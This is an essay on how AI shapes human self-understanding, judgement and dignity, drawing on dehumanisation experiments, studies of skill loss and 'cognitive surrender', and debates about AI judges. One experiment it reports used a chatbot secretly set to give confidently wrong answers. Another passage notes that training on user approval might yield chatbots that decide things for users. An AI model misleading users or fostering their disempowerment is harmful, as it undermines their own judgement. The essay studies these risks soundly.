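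Theology comes in with the reason why a person is not a project. Catholic teaching holds that God made each person and loves her before she has achieved anything, so she has no worth left to earn. An atheist can accept the conclusion, since Kant reached something close to it from people's capacity to reason about what to do. It is harder for her to take over the idea that life is a gift, along with the gratitude for its limits that goes with that idea. Without it, needing eight hours' sleep is just a nuisance, and a safe pill that cut it to four would be good news. The secular version of the complaint is therefore narrower. It applies to people who can no longer see themselves in any other way, and leaves alone the runner who optimises her training and then goes to the pub. (The Pope also denies that AI has experiences, but his criticism of optimising doesn't depend on that.)

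### "So r u"

Bengio's question to Vallor still needs an answer, because he may be right. If the brain is a machine, someone who comes to see herself as a machine has learned something. A patient who finds out that his heart is a pump hasn't lost anything. On this view, a true description can't take anything away from us, and people who complain about it are only regretting the loss of a mistaken belief.

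In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots". Languagehat's *linguist vs chatbots* defines a stochastic parrot as something that stitches words together according to the probability of their combining, "but without any reference to meaning". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then joked, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". An essay in Aeon treats the exchange as the latest instance of an old dispute. Thomas Hobbes had claimed that human beings are nothing but machines, and Jeremy Bentham came to think that calculable laws could govern how people live. Romantics such as Coleridge answered that the clockwork model endangered what makes people human.

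Weil (2023) gave the short reply in the title of her profile of Bender, *You Are Not a Parrot*. A longer reply would distinguish being a machine from being a parrot. A woman who shouts that the pan is hot means the pan, even if her brain produced the warning by calculating probabilities. So a person could be entirely a machine and still not be a parrot. Altman might say that language models mean things too. If they do, neither they nor we are parrots, and Bender is wrong about the models. That would be a reason to think more of the models, but not to think less of people.

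Some philosophers have tried to block the reply earlier, by denying that a machine could have a mind at all. Leibniz, as the essay in Aeon retells it, imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill, where a visitor could walk around inside and see whirring parts but nothing that looked like experience. But a visitor to an equally enlarged stomach would see molecules bumping into one another and nothing that looked like digestion, even though stomachs do digest. The mill illustrates well how puzzling experience is, but it doesn't refute Bengio. Vallor doesn't try to refute him either, since she accepts that computational theories of the mind are respectable.

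A better reply is that the description is true but incomplete. A pawnbroker who weighs a widow's wedding ring and tells her that it is four grams of 18-carat gold has made no error. But if she goes home believing that the ring was never more than that, she has lost something, although nobody has told her anything false. Mudd makes a similar point about intelligence. She writes that people value AI for its outputs and are mostly indifferent to how it reaches them, but value human intelligence partly for the learning behind it. If a student and a chatbot are described only as things that turn questions into answers, the chatbot may well seem better, but even an accurate description of this kind can leave out the three years in which the student learned to change her mind.

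A mechanist can object that a complete description of the widow would include her brain, and so everything the ring means to her. That seems right if mechanism is true, but people don't use complete descriptions in daily life. The manager at the call centre sees the woman who works there as a 74 rather than as eighty-six billion neurons, because somebody chose a description that was short and useful for planning shifts. Whether mechanism is true therefore settles less than either side tends to think. Many people who believe that the brain is a machine love their children, and an employer could treat staff as parts while believing that they have immortal souls.

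### What experiments have found

Researchers can test whether contact with AI changes how people see one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five main studies on Prolific, a website for paid online research, and registered their plans in advance. They proposed that when a machine seems to have feelings, people start to put it in the same category as humans. Because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person does, this would lower their view of the whole category, including humans.

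In the first study, participants watched a humanoid robot called Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. They then said how willing they were to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and fitting warehouse staff with wristbands that track every movement. Those who had seen the dancing were more willing, although both groups were unwilling on average.

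The table gives the main comparisons. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Participants | Warmer AI, compared with cooler AI | Measure | Warmer | Cooler | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Robot dancing, or doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
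| 2 | 451 in all | The same videos | Dehumanisation of people in general (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| 2 | (as above) | The same videos, with text about X-ray vision | Dehumanisation of people in general (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 651 in all | Therapy program, or survey-analysis program | Dehumanisation of people in general (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | Article on AI's emotional skills, or on its emotional limits | Humanness of an ordinary person (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 | 0.27 |
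| 5 | 331 | Assistant that adapts its tone, or one that writes summaries | Humanness of a human operator (0–100) | 83.7 | 88.3 | 0.23 |

Two of the studies also involved money. In the fourth, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card for a prize draw. Of those who had read that AI was good with emotions, 65 per cent chose Amazon, against 52 per cent of those who had read that it wasn't. In the fifth, participants could give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff. Of those who had read about the assistant that adapts its tone, 37 per cent did so, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read about the plainer one.

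The result with X-ray vision is awkward for Vallor. Some participants in the second study read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. For them, the dancing robot made people seem more human than the parkour robot did. Kim and McGill think that such a strange ability marks the robot as an outsider, so people seem more human by contrast. In the third study, a medical diagnosis program that was impressive at thinking but had no emotional skills left participants' view of people about the same as the survey program did (2.92 against 2.86). In these experiments, machines that seemed to feel damaged participants' view of people, but superhuman ability did not.

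The extent of the damage is hard to judge. The effects are small, and several, including the gift-card result, are barely statistically significant. Participants answered within minutes of meeting the AI, and Kim and McGill claim only that attitudes changed "at least transiently". Every group met some AI, so the studies can compare warm AI with cool AI but can't compare either with no AI. In the fourth study, the article on AI's limits described machines as lacking "intrinsic human empathy and intuition", which praises people and may have raised readers' opinion of humans while the other article had no effect. Without a neutral article for comparison, the study can't rule this out. Outside the laboratory, the survey of adolescents by Pan and colleagues found that heavier users of AI rated humans about the same as lighter users did, which isn't what one would expect if daily contact steadily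 lowered people's opinion of humans.

Other researchers have studied these steps separately. Stanley and Kay (2024), in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, found that people object less to exploiting workers who seem to lack warmth and emotion. Their eight studies had 5,923 participants in total, so there is more data linking a machine-like view of workers to tolerance of their mistreatment than there is linking AI to that view. In the four studies of *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects*, people who tended to treat objects as human also tended to dehumanise other people, and using humanlike devices was associated with both. Some of this evidence is correlational, and loneliness, for instance, might lead people both to talk to a smart speaker and to think badly of their neighbours.

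These findings and the AI effect can both be real, because the studies asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how much of it other people have. A customer might believe that love is essential to being human and still doubt that the water company's staff have much of it. Neither question is quite about self-understanding, and Kim and McGill leave open how warm machines affect people's view of themselves. They suggest that staff who work beside such machines might come to accept worse conditions, or might hold on to their own humanity more tightly.

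LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends that companies stress what AI can do that humans can't, and remind customers when they are talking to a real person. The X-ray result gives some support to the first suggestion, but these studies haven't tested the second. Firms that sell AI companions and therapists have little reason to follow either, since much of what they sell is an AI that seems to understand the customer's feelings.

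## Handing over judgement to AI

A person can think very highly of human beings and still stop making up her own mind if she has an assistant that is usually right and a habit of agreeing with it. The people of the imagined town stopped judging for themselves because they let AI write their letters and settle their quarrels, yet none of them thought any less of humanity.

In his Scientific American essay, Eisikovits gave examples of judgements that people are passing to algorithms: whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. These differ more than he acknowledged. Someone who lets an app choose a film loses very little, but a bank manager who lets software choose borrowers gives up a decision about other people, and he may owe it to them to decide himself. Whether people are losing their judgement therefore depends partly on which decisions they hand over.

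### Tasks, advice and ends

A person who asks her AI assistant to book a train that reaches Leeds before ten is delegating a task. She knows why she is going, and she can see whether the ticket is right. When her cardiologist tells her to take a statin and she agrees, she is deferring to an expert. She can't check the advice herself, but she can check that he is a cardiologist, and she has her own reason to listen, because she wants to stay alive. If the tablets make her legs ache so much that she can't walk in the hills, she may decide that they aren't worth taking, and his greater knowledge of hearts doesn't make that decision wrong.

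Letting something else set her ends is different, because she then also relies on it to tell her what the trains and tablets are for.

Everyone gets some of their ends from others, such as parents, friends and churches. Judgement depends on whether they have weighed those ends. If a friend drags the surveyor along to a choir and she finds that she loves it, singing is now her own end, although it was his idea. But singing may never become her own end if she goes every Thursday for five years because it is in her calendar.

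*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical person who starts by delegating tasks to an AI assistant and, without noticing, gives up setting her own goals. The assistant first handles her schedule, then drafts her emails. Eventually it suggests her goals and manages her professional relationships to achieve them, and she becomes "a passive approver of plans initiated by the AI".

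A surveyor who has an AI assistant manage her calendar is delegating a task. Whether the same is true of her emails depends on their content. Requesting a quote from a drilling firm is a task too, but replying to a colleague who wants her support in a complaint against their boss involves a decision, and if the assistant writes the reply from scratch, it has made that decision. Suppose the assistant then works out that she could become a partner in two years and starts arranging lunches with the people who will vote. She enjoys the lunches and approves every one, but she has never asked herself whether she wants to be a partner or would rather work four days a week and see more of her son. The same lunches would have been delegation if she had wanted the partnership and asked for a plan.

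So approving other people's plans isn't a problem in itself. Government ministers do it routinely, and a good minister knows what the plans are for. Leibo and colleagues present the case as a plausible path, connected with the gradual disempowerment of whole societies, but give no figures on how many people are on it. They also don't discuss deference, which may be how a person goes from delegating emails to delegating goals. The surveyor finds that her assistant's answers are right about drilling firms, then tax, then contract law. By the time she gets her goals from it, she is used to accepting its answers, although correct answers about tax are no evidence that it is right about what she should want.

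### Losing autonomy or losing agency

In a keynote lecture published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that people will feel a steady pull to hand over their judgement to AI. He says they will use AI more and more to stay competitive, and will gain the most when they give it a broad goal, because this often works better than supervising each step. At some point the judgement is no longer theirs, and they have lost their autonomy to a kind of "autocomplete for life". Those who refuse the help keep their autonomy but get less done, and so lose agency, by which he means the ability to pursue their ends effectively.

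The surveyor feels both sides of this. If she turns the assistant off, she will be answering emails at nine in the evening while a colleague who left his on takes a client to dinner.

The dilemma is mainly about means, which makes it less severe than it looks. She could let the assistant plan every step of winning new clients and still decide for herself whether she wants any. Handing over that decision too would probably not make her more effective, because if the assistant picks the goals and then reaches them, she is no better at achieving *her* goals. In practice, though, it is easy to lose track of which goals are means and which are ends. She may set out to grow the business to pay off her mortgage, and still be organising her week around growth long after the mortgage is gone. The pressure to hand over decisions is also weaker where nobody is competing. A retired man, for example,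 can keep growing tomatoes his own way even if they turn out badly.

Koralus looks for a solution in good philosophical conversation, where another person's questions may change my view but the view is still mine. He says a sophist can raise the same objections as a philosopher, so no fixed list of questions separates them. The philosopher differs in trying to find the truth together with the other person. Koralus then wonders whether AI would need a good deal of autonomy to support ours, since nothing can seek the truth without some. I'm not convinced that it would, because a student can think hard and well with a printed dialogue by Plato, and the book isn't seeking the truth. But Plato was seeking it, and somebody behind the AI assistant may have to as well.

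### How delegation could feed itself

Eisikovits predicted that people will get worse at judging as they do less of it. Other writers extend this into a feedback loop. Someone who delegates a kind of judgement gets less practice at it, so she becomes worse at it and at checking the machine, since checking often uses the same skill. She then finds fewer mistakes, which makes the machine seem better than it is and her own opinion seem less reliable, so she delegates more.

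There is some evidence for each step. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) collect earlier studies of professionals who used decision-support software. As financial staff relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided. Auditors who had mostly worked with support systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Buijsman and colleagues stress this loss of confidence because a doctor who doubts herself is less likely to overrule the software even when she is right. They also describe students whose feedback on one another's work got worse when AI prompts were removed. This shows that the students depended on the prompts, but not that they lost a skill, since they may never have had it.

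The fullest account of the loop comes from *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study at a hospital group in North America. It followed 42 professionals who were starting to use an AI system for planning radiation treatment. The system proposes how to aim the dose at a tumour while sparing healthy organs, and staff review and adjust the plan. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observed sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

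The system was a success by the usual measures, and planning became 15 per cent faster. But dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans, had each normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, and now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but this now happened less often. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. A physicist described the last step of the loop, in which he doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI.

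This is good evidence of what the staff experienced but weaker evidence of what happened to their skills. Nobody had timed the dosimetrists before the system arrived. The closest thing to a test was an informal exercise, without a comparison group, in which a couple of them made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to. Not everyone came to defer to the AI, and one senior doctor ignored its plan altogether for a patient with unusual anatomy. Ehsan and colleagues think newer staff are more at risk, because they have not yet fully learned to plan by hand.

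One administrator asked the obvious question: "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

### Ninety right answers in a hundred

The administrator's question is reasonable. Suppose an AI reads 100 X-rays for fractures and gets 90 right. Anna always follows it, so she also gets 90 right. Ben looks at every X-ray and overrules the AI 13 times, correcting 5 of its 10 errors but rejecting 8 of its right answers. He gets 90 + 5 − 8 = 87 right.

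Anna scores higher than Ben, and she could have done so without looking at the X-rays. If a third person, Carol, studies every X-ray as carefully as Ben does and happens to agree with the AI each time, she also scores 90. We therefore can't tell from accuracy who is doing the judging.

As the AI improves, it gets harder for Ben to be more accurate than the AI by overruling it. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that he corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that he wrongly overrules. He gets *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c* of cases right, which is more than the AI does only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pw*. If he corrects half the AI's errors and the AI is right in 90 out of 100 cases, he does better than the AI only if he wrongly overrules fewer than 5 of its 90 right answers. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, he has to wrongly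 overrule fewer than about one right answer in 200. A hospital that looks only at accuracy therefore has more and more reason to tell Ben to stop interfering, even if he is as skilled and careful as ever, so the loop can continue without anyone being lazy.

Patients could reasonably prefer Anna. Someone with a broken wrist wants the break found and isn't responsible for maintaining Ben's judgement. But the patient may need Ben if the system fails, because by then Anna won't be much help.

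A better measure would compare how often people overrule the AI when it is wrong with how often they do so when it is right. Ben overrules it 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong and about 9 per cent of the time when it is right, which shows that he can tell the difference to some extent. Anna and Carol never overrule it, so even this measure can't distinguish between them. To do that, the hospital would have to ask for their answers before showing them the AI's.

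### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton School, measured how often people overrule a chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* distinguishes "cognitive offloading", where a person uses a tool as part of her own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", where she adopts the tool's answer with little or no scrutiny. The researchers ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people and registered their plans in advance.

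The participants answered seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some participants had a chatbot beside the question, which they could use or ignore. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the obvious wrong answer to others.

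In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles. The third experiment also tested a remedy. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they were right.

| | First experiment | Third, no rewards | Third, rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
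| Correct when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Overruled it when it was right | 7.3% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Overruled it when it was wrong | 20.2% | 20.0% | 42.3% |

(The last two rows count only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.)

People in the first experiment followed the chatbot's wrong answers four times in five. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong. The second experiment gave some participants only thirty seconds per puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent) as its right ones (67 per cent).

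"Four times in five" overstates the surrender, though. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed it would have said 10p anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46 to 32 per cent is a better guide, because Shaw and Nave decided at random who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. Trusting it was also sensible, since a real chatbot is very good at puzzles like these and nobody had warned the participants that this one would mislead them. Shaw and Nave grant that surrender isn't always irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

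A single-sitting experiment also can't show that anyone's judgement has declined over time. It shows how people treated a chatbot that day, on questions with a right answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as an argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but results from seven puzzles can't support a claim that broad.

### Where the loop can break

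Some of the radiation staff found ways out of the loop. One made it a rule to plan at least one case a week without the AI. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet is an easy way to find out who is an Anna and who is a Carol. But Ehsan and colleagues describe such habits as the exception. When a physicist argued in a workshop for protected time to practise by hand, an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell when they were 15% faster with the AI.

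Losing a skill also doesn't always weaken the ability to check the result. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is burnt, and a driver who has forgotten how to read a map will notice when the satnav takes her to the wrong town. The loop is weaker where results come quickly and anyone can judge them. Errors in a radiation plan have to be caught before treatment, because nobody can undo the dose.

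Rewards and feedback can interrupt the last step, in which weak checking leads to more delegation. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people overruled wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and people also followed right answers slightly more often. This is encouraging, although people still accepted most of the wrong answers they consulted the chatbot about. The experiment introduced rewards and feedback together, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement.

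Buijsman and colleagues recommend that designers tell users when a system is likely to fail, divide roles clearly between people and machines, provide training that protects skills, and add steps at well-chosen points that make people stop and think before they choose.

Nearly all of these remedies need someone who can say what the right answer was. Nobody can tell the surveyor after each lunch that becoming a partner wasn't what they wanted. When AI starts to set people's goals, feedback is scarce and tends to come years late.

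### What people ask chatbots to decide

The largest study of how people hand over such decisions, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had AI models rate the conversations. These ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95 per cent of the time.

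On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Most delegation doesn't meet this definition. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. Deferring to others isn't disempowering in itself either, since children rightly defer to their parents and patients to their doctors.

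A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or the user systematically leaves moral judgements to it. Each of the three kinds of severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common, the potential for a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent. But people have a great many conversations with chatbots, and at that rate a hundred million a day would include 76,000 of this kind.

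The rates were much higher when people talked about their lives. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up some 40 per cent of use. People asked whether they were in the wrong, whether someone loved them and what they should text back. In the more serious cases, they often accepted the AI's scripts word for word, including how many hours to wait before sending them.

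In 0.018 per cent of conversations, people went on to act in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Typically they sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had written or coached them to write, and then regretted it. Some of them said, "It wasn't me." Unlike them, the brother in the imagined town, who couldn't explain his own letter of forgiveness, did not come to regret it.

That points to a weakness in the measure, which detects only people who still have enough judgement to notice that the message wasn't theirs and who return to the same conversation to say so. It would miss someone who had handed over her goals completely, because she would have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a likely lower bound for similar reasons, and they draw no conclusion from finding no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. Their method also can't detect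 a loss of skill, because it looks at single conversations rather than at the same people over time.

Among conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations in users' feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. The approval ratings worry me more than the trend. Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, so if users like handing over decisions, training may produce chatbots that make decisions for them. But as Sharma and colleagues say, people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the chatbots are giving them what they want.

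### Enfeeblement and care

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a related danger "enfeeblement". He fears that as AI does more of the work, people will gradually lose the knowledge they need to keep their civilisation going. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes his image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell thinks the remedy has to be partly cultural, and hopes for an ethos that values autonomy, agency and ability.

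Russell worries about the enfeeblement of humanity as a whole. Hardly anyone could run a power station, which is fine as long as some people can. Enfeeblement sets in when the last of them retire and nobody else has learned how. A society could guard against this by keeping a few thousand engineers in practice, much as some armies still teach officers to use a paper map.

Rousse, a philosopher, thinks the capacity to care is more at risk. He uses "care" to mean that things matter to a person, which is broader than affection and can be morally good or bad. Drug cartels, for example, care about their business. He divides caring into four skills, which he thinks people lose if they don't practise them.

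*Receptivity* is being struck by something before working out what use it is, as when people fall in love. Rousse thinks dating apps work against it by setting out the options in advance. *Linguistic articulation* is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can take up. Once women had coined the phrase "sexual harassment", they could organise against something that had been hard to name. *Commitment under uncertainty* is staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee. *Conscientious coordination* is making requests, making and keeping promises, and repairing things when someone lets the others down.

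This explains what was missing from the brother's letter better than a loss of ability does. He may be able to write good letters, but he never spent an hour starting sentences and crossing them out, which might have shown him whether he forgave his sister. Keeping specialists in practice would satisfy Russell, but it doesn't address Rousse's concern, because no specialist can go through that process for the brother.

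Rousse offers no evidence that caring fades in this way, and there is reason to doubt it. Rich people have had secretaries and matchmakers for centuries, and many of them still cared deeply about things. A florist who no longer does her own invoices may care more about flowers. Delegation may also affect some of the four skills more than others. An assistant that finds a time for six people to meet takes away a chore, while one that apologises for a missed deadline takes away part of how a person earns trust. Rousse concludes that AI enfeebles people when it removes occasions to practise these skills and engages them when it supports the practice, as it might by asking the brother what he was still angry about.

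### Writing, calculators and AI

People have worried about losing skills before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful, because they would rely on it instead of their own memory. The king was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic. But writing also let people set out longer arguments than they could hold in their heads, and check them later. Calculators had a similar effect on a smaller scale, and mathematicians continued to do mathematics after adopting them.

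This is a strong reply to any claim that losing a skill means losing agency, and Buijsman and colleagues accept much of the reply. They say a programmer who forgets how to write code alone may have lost nothing that matters if she can now produce more with AI, because people often give up some independence in one task to gain more control over their larger goals.

Elon University asked experts how AI would affect the experience of being human over the coming decade, and published nearly 200 of their opinion essays in *Being Human in 2035*. In his essay, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) called today's language models information-retrieval tools, and wrote that anyone who thinks "buggy search engines" fundamentally change humanity has a weird notion of "fundamental". Even so, he expected AI to make people redundant in some ways, and thought it urgent to ask how they could keep a sense of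 dignity. The search-engine comparison is now outdated, since Koralus says that he routinely uses AI to clarify his views and work out arguments in philosophy, which goes beyond retrieving information.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest that AI differs in an important way from writing, calculators and other tools, which usually give signs when they fail. A crack in a shovel is visible. Even with a machine as complicated as an MRI scanner, radiologists know that a scan will blur if the patient stops holding his breath, and they can pause it. An AI system often gives its wrong answers in the same manner as its right ones, so users can't tell when to stop trusting it and think for themselves. This difference is real, but it may shrink if developers learn to make systems that reliably flag their own doubtful answers.

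The other difference is in who chooses the ends. When people handed arithmetic to calculators, they still decided what the sums were for, and had more time to think about it. With AI they can hand over that decision too, in the same conversation and often without noticing, as the surveyor did. Better warnings wouldn't help her, because the assistant made no mistakes. This isn't wholly new, since priests, parents and ambitious spouses have also set people's ends for them. But a parent who wants her daughter to become a partner usually says so, so the daughter can argue back.

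## Human dignity and whether AI can damage it

The surveyor chose to let an assistant set her goals, but people can also lose standing through what others do, even if they never touch a computer. Suppose Joan, who is 78, is learning to walk again after a stroke. Her insurer uses software to decide how many days of rehabilitation it will pay for, and Joan gets seventeen. A manager called Colin approves two hundred of these decisions a day without reading the files. On the eighteenth day Joan goes home, where she can't reach the kettle.

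Many people would call this an affront to Joan's dignity, but they could mean different things. They might mean that she is living badly, that nobody gave her a hearing, or that she has a worth that the insurer overlooked.

### What people mean by dignity

In paragraph 52 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) distinguishes four senses of dignity: moral, social, existential and ontological. The Vatican's doctrinal office had explained the same four in its 2024 declaration, *Dignitas infinita*.

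*Moral dignity* depends on how someone uses his freedom. He loses some of it if he approves decisions that his conscience tells him are wrong. *Social dignity* depends on living conditions, and extreme poverty can take it away. *Existential dignity* is being able to live with some peace, joy and hope. Illness, addiction or a violent home can destroy it, even for someone with plenty of money. *Ontological dignity* is the worth a person has because she exists and because God made and loves her. Nothing she does or suffers can remove it. The *America* editorial *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026) likewise traces human worth to God's action, which gives people an origin and a destination that no machine shares.

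Kant reached a similar conclusion without relying on God's love. In the *Groundwork*, he divided valuable things into those with a price and those with a dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent that could replace it. If a waiter ruins a coat, the restaurant can buy another one, but if a hospital loses a child, it can't make amends by giving the parents a different child, even a cleverer one. On this view, AI can lower the price of people's work without affecting their dignity. A solicitor who used to charge £300 an hour for reading contracts has the same dignity even if software now does it for pennies.

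The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity, the high rank held by bishops, judges and earls. In seventeenth-century England, for example, a creditor could have a shopkeeper arrested for debt but not a countess. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), Waldron argues that modern law gives everyone the high rank once reserved for a few. He means rank among people, which is separate from the belief that humans stand above other beings. One sign of this rank is that a court has to hear a burglar's side of the story. The law treats him as someone who can understand the rules and may have something to say about how they apply to him.

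### How dignity can be at risk if nobody can lose it

If Joan's worth is unconditional, she has as much of it on her kitchen floor as she had in the rehabilitation unit. AI then seems unable to threaten human dignity, and the popes and philosophers who warn of this threat seem to be worrying about something they themselves call impossible.

The usual answer is that dignity gives a person a claim on others that remains even when they ignore it. Similarly, if Colin borrows £50 from his sister and never pays it back, he still owes her the money, which is why she has a right to be annoyed. Torturers wrong a man no less on the second day than on the first, which would not be so if the torture had destroyed his dignity.

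Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, gives a version of this answer in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She thinks people can degrade someone in two ways, even if that person's dignity is inviolable: by showing that they don't take the person's worth seriously, and by undermining the person's ability to live a life worthy of it. Colin does the first to Joan by giving his approval without reading, and sending her home too early does the second.

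If the software has no attitudes, it can't disrespect Joan any more than a landslide can disrespect the people it buries. Any disrespect must come from Colin or the people who bought the software, so their reasons matter. If the insurer bought it to avoid arguing with patients, it treated them with contempt. But if the insurer bought it after finding that its human reviewers were sending people home too early, it was taking patients seriously, even if the software later made a mistake about Joan.

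The idea that dignity remains even when it is not respected fits ontological dignity well, because disrespect is the only thing that can go wrong with dignity in that sense. It fits the other three senses less well.

People can lose their social dignity. Joan's depends on whether she can eat, wash and keep warm, so an insurer could clearly damage it. Employers could damage people's social dignity too. Commonweal reports that Leo considers unemployment a grave evil because meaningful work is one of the main ways people contribute to the common good. AI might take such work away from a great many people. It might also improve the living conditions of others, for instance by bringing cheap diagnosis to villages that have never had a doctor.

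People can lose their existential dignity even when everyone behaves well. For example, an agency might replace a translator with AI, give him a generous pension and hold a party where his colleagues say kind things and mean them. A year later, he might be unable to think of a reason to get dressed, even though nobody has failed to respect him.

Colin can lose his moral dignity only through his own choices, but the software makes it easier to lose. He now sees a column of numbers and a button, whereas he had to read about patients' falls and their stairs when he decided cases himself.

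Dignity in Waldron's sense is a legal status, a rank that once belonged to earls and now belongs to everyone, so the law can withdraw it. If courts stopped letting defendants reply to the case against them because the courts' software made no use of the replies, defendants would lose part of that rank, even if everyone still believed in the infinite worth of each human being.

A Catholic would say that these senses of "dignity" belong together, though using one word for so many may seem odd. On this view, Joan's ontological worth is the reason anybody should care whether she can reach the kettle.

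### A judge that has never feared prison

Susienka is mainly concerned with grave decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. She sets aside self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where people often have no time to take back control.

1. Anyone facing a grave decision deserves what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents, whatever they have done.
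2. Giving her this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, by endorsing it for this particular person and understanding what it will mean for her life.
3. Only a moral agent can bear that weight, and being one takes self-consciousness, feelings and a share in human vulnerability.
4. AI has none of these.
5. So people who leave such a decision to AI deny her the respect she deserves, even if the decision is correct.

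Most critics of AI in the courts object that it is biased or that nobody is accountable for its mistakes. Susienka's conclusion would still hold even if engineers and lawmakers solved both problems, so it is fair to test her argument on a court that has neither problem.

Suppose that for every thousand defendants, human judges convict twenty innocent people, while an AI judge convicts five and is no harder on the poor than on the rich. With the AI judge, fifteen more innocent people per thousand go home instead of to prison. It is hard to imagine any of them preferring a human judge. Convicting an innocent man also fails to treat him as he deserves and takes years of his life. Susienka can reply that the AI judge fails to give any of the thousand defendants recognition. That is a real loss if her premises are true, but surely a smaller one for each defendant than a wrongful conviction.

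She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge. She therefore identifies a drawback of AI judges but doesn't show that it always outweighs their benefits.

The AI judge does less well at sentencing. Either a man broke into the shop or he didn't, so it makes sense to say a machine is more accurate about this than a judge. It is much less clear what it would mean to be more accurate about how many months he deserves. Programmers could compare the machine's sentences with those judges have given, but a perfect score would show only that it agrees with judges. They could instead check how well it predicts reoffending, but a man doesn't deserve a longer sentence just because people like him tend to reoffend.

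An unjust law produces unjust results even when it is applied perfectly. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any claim about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A machine that applied the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 without error or bias would have sent every fugitive back to slavery. After people in Boston rescued the fugitive Shadrach Minkins from a courtroom in 1851, juries convicted none of those tried for it. Human judgement was not a reliable protection, though. That same year in Boston, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw, who disliked slavery, refused to free another fugitive, Thomas Sims.

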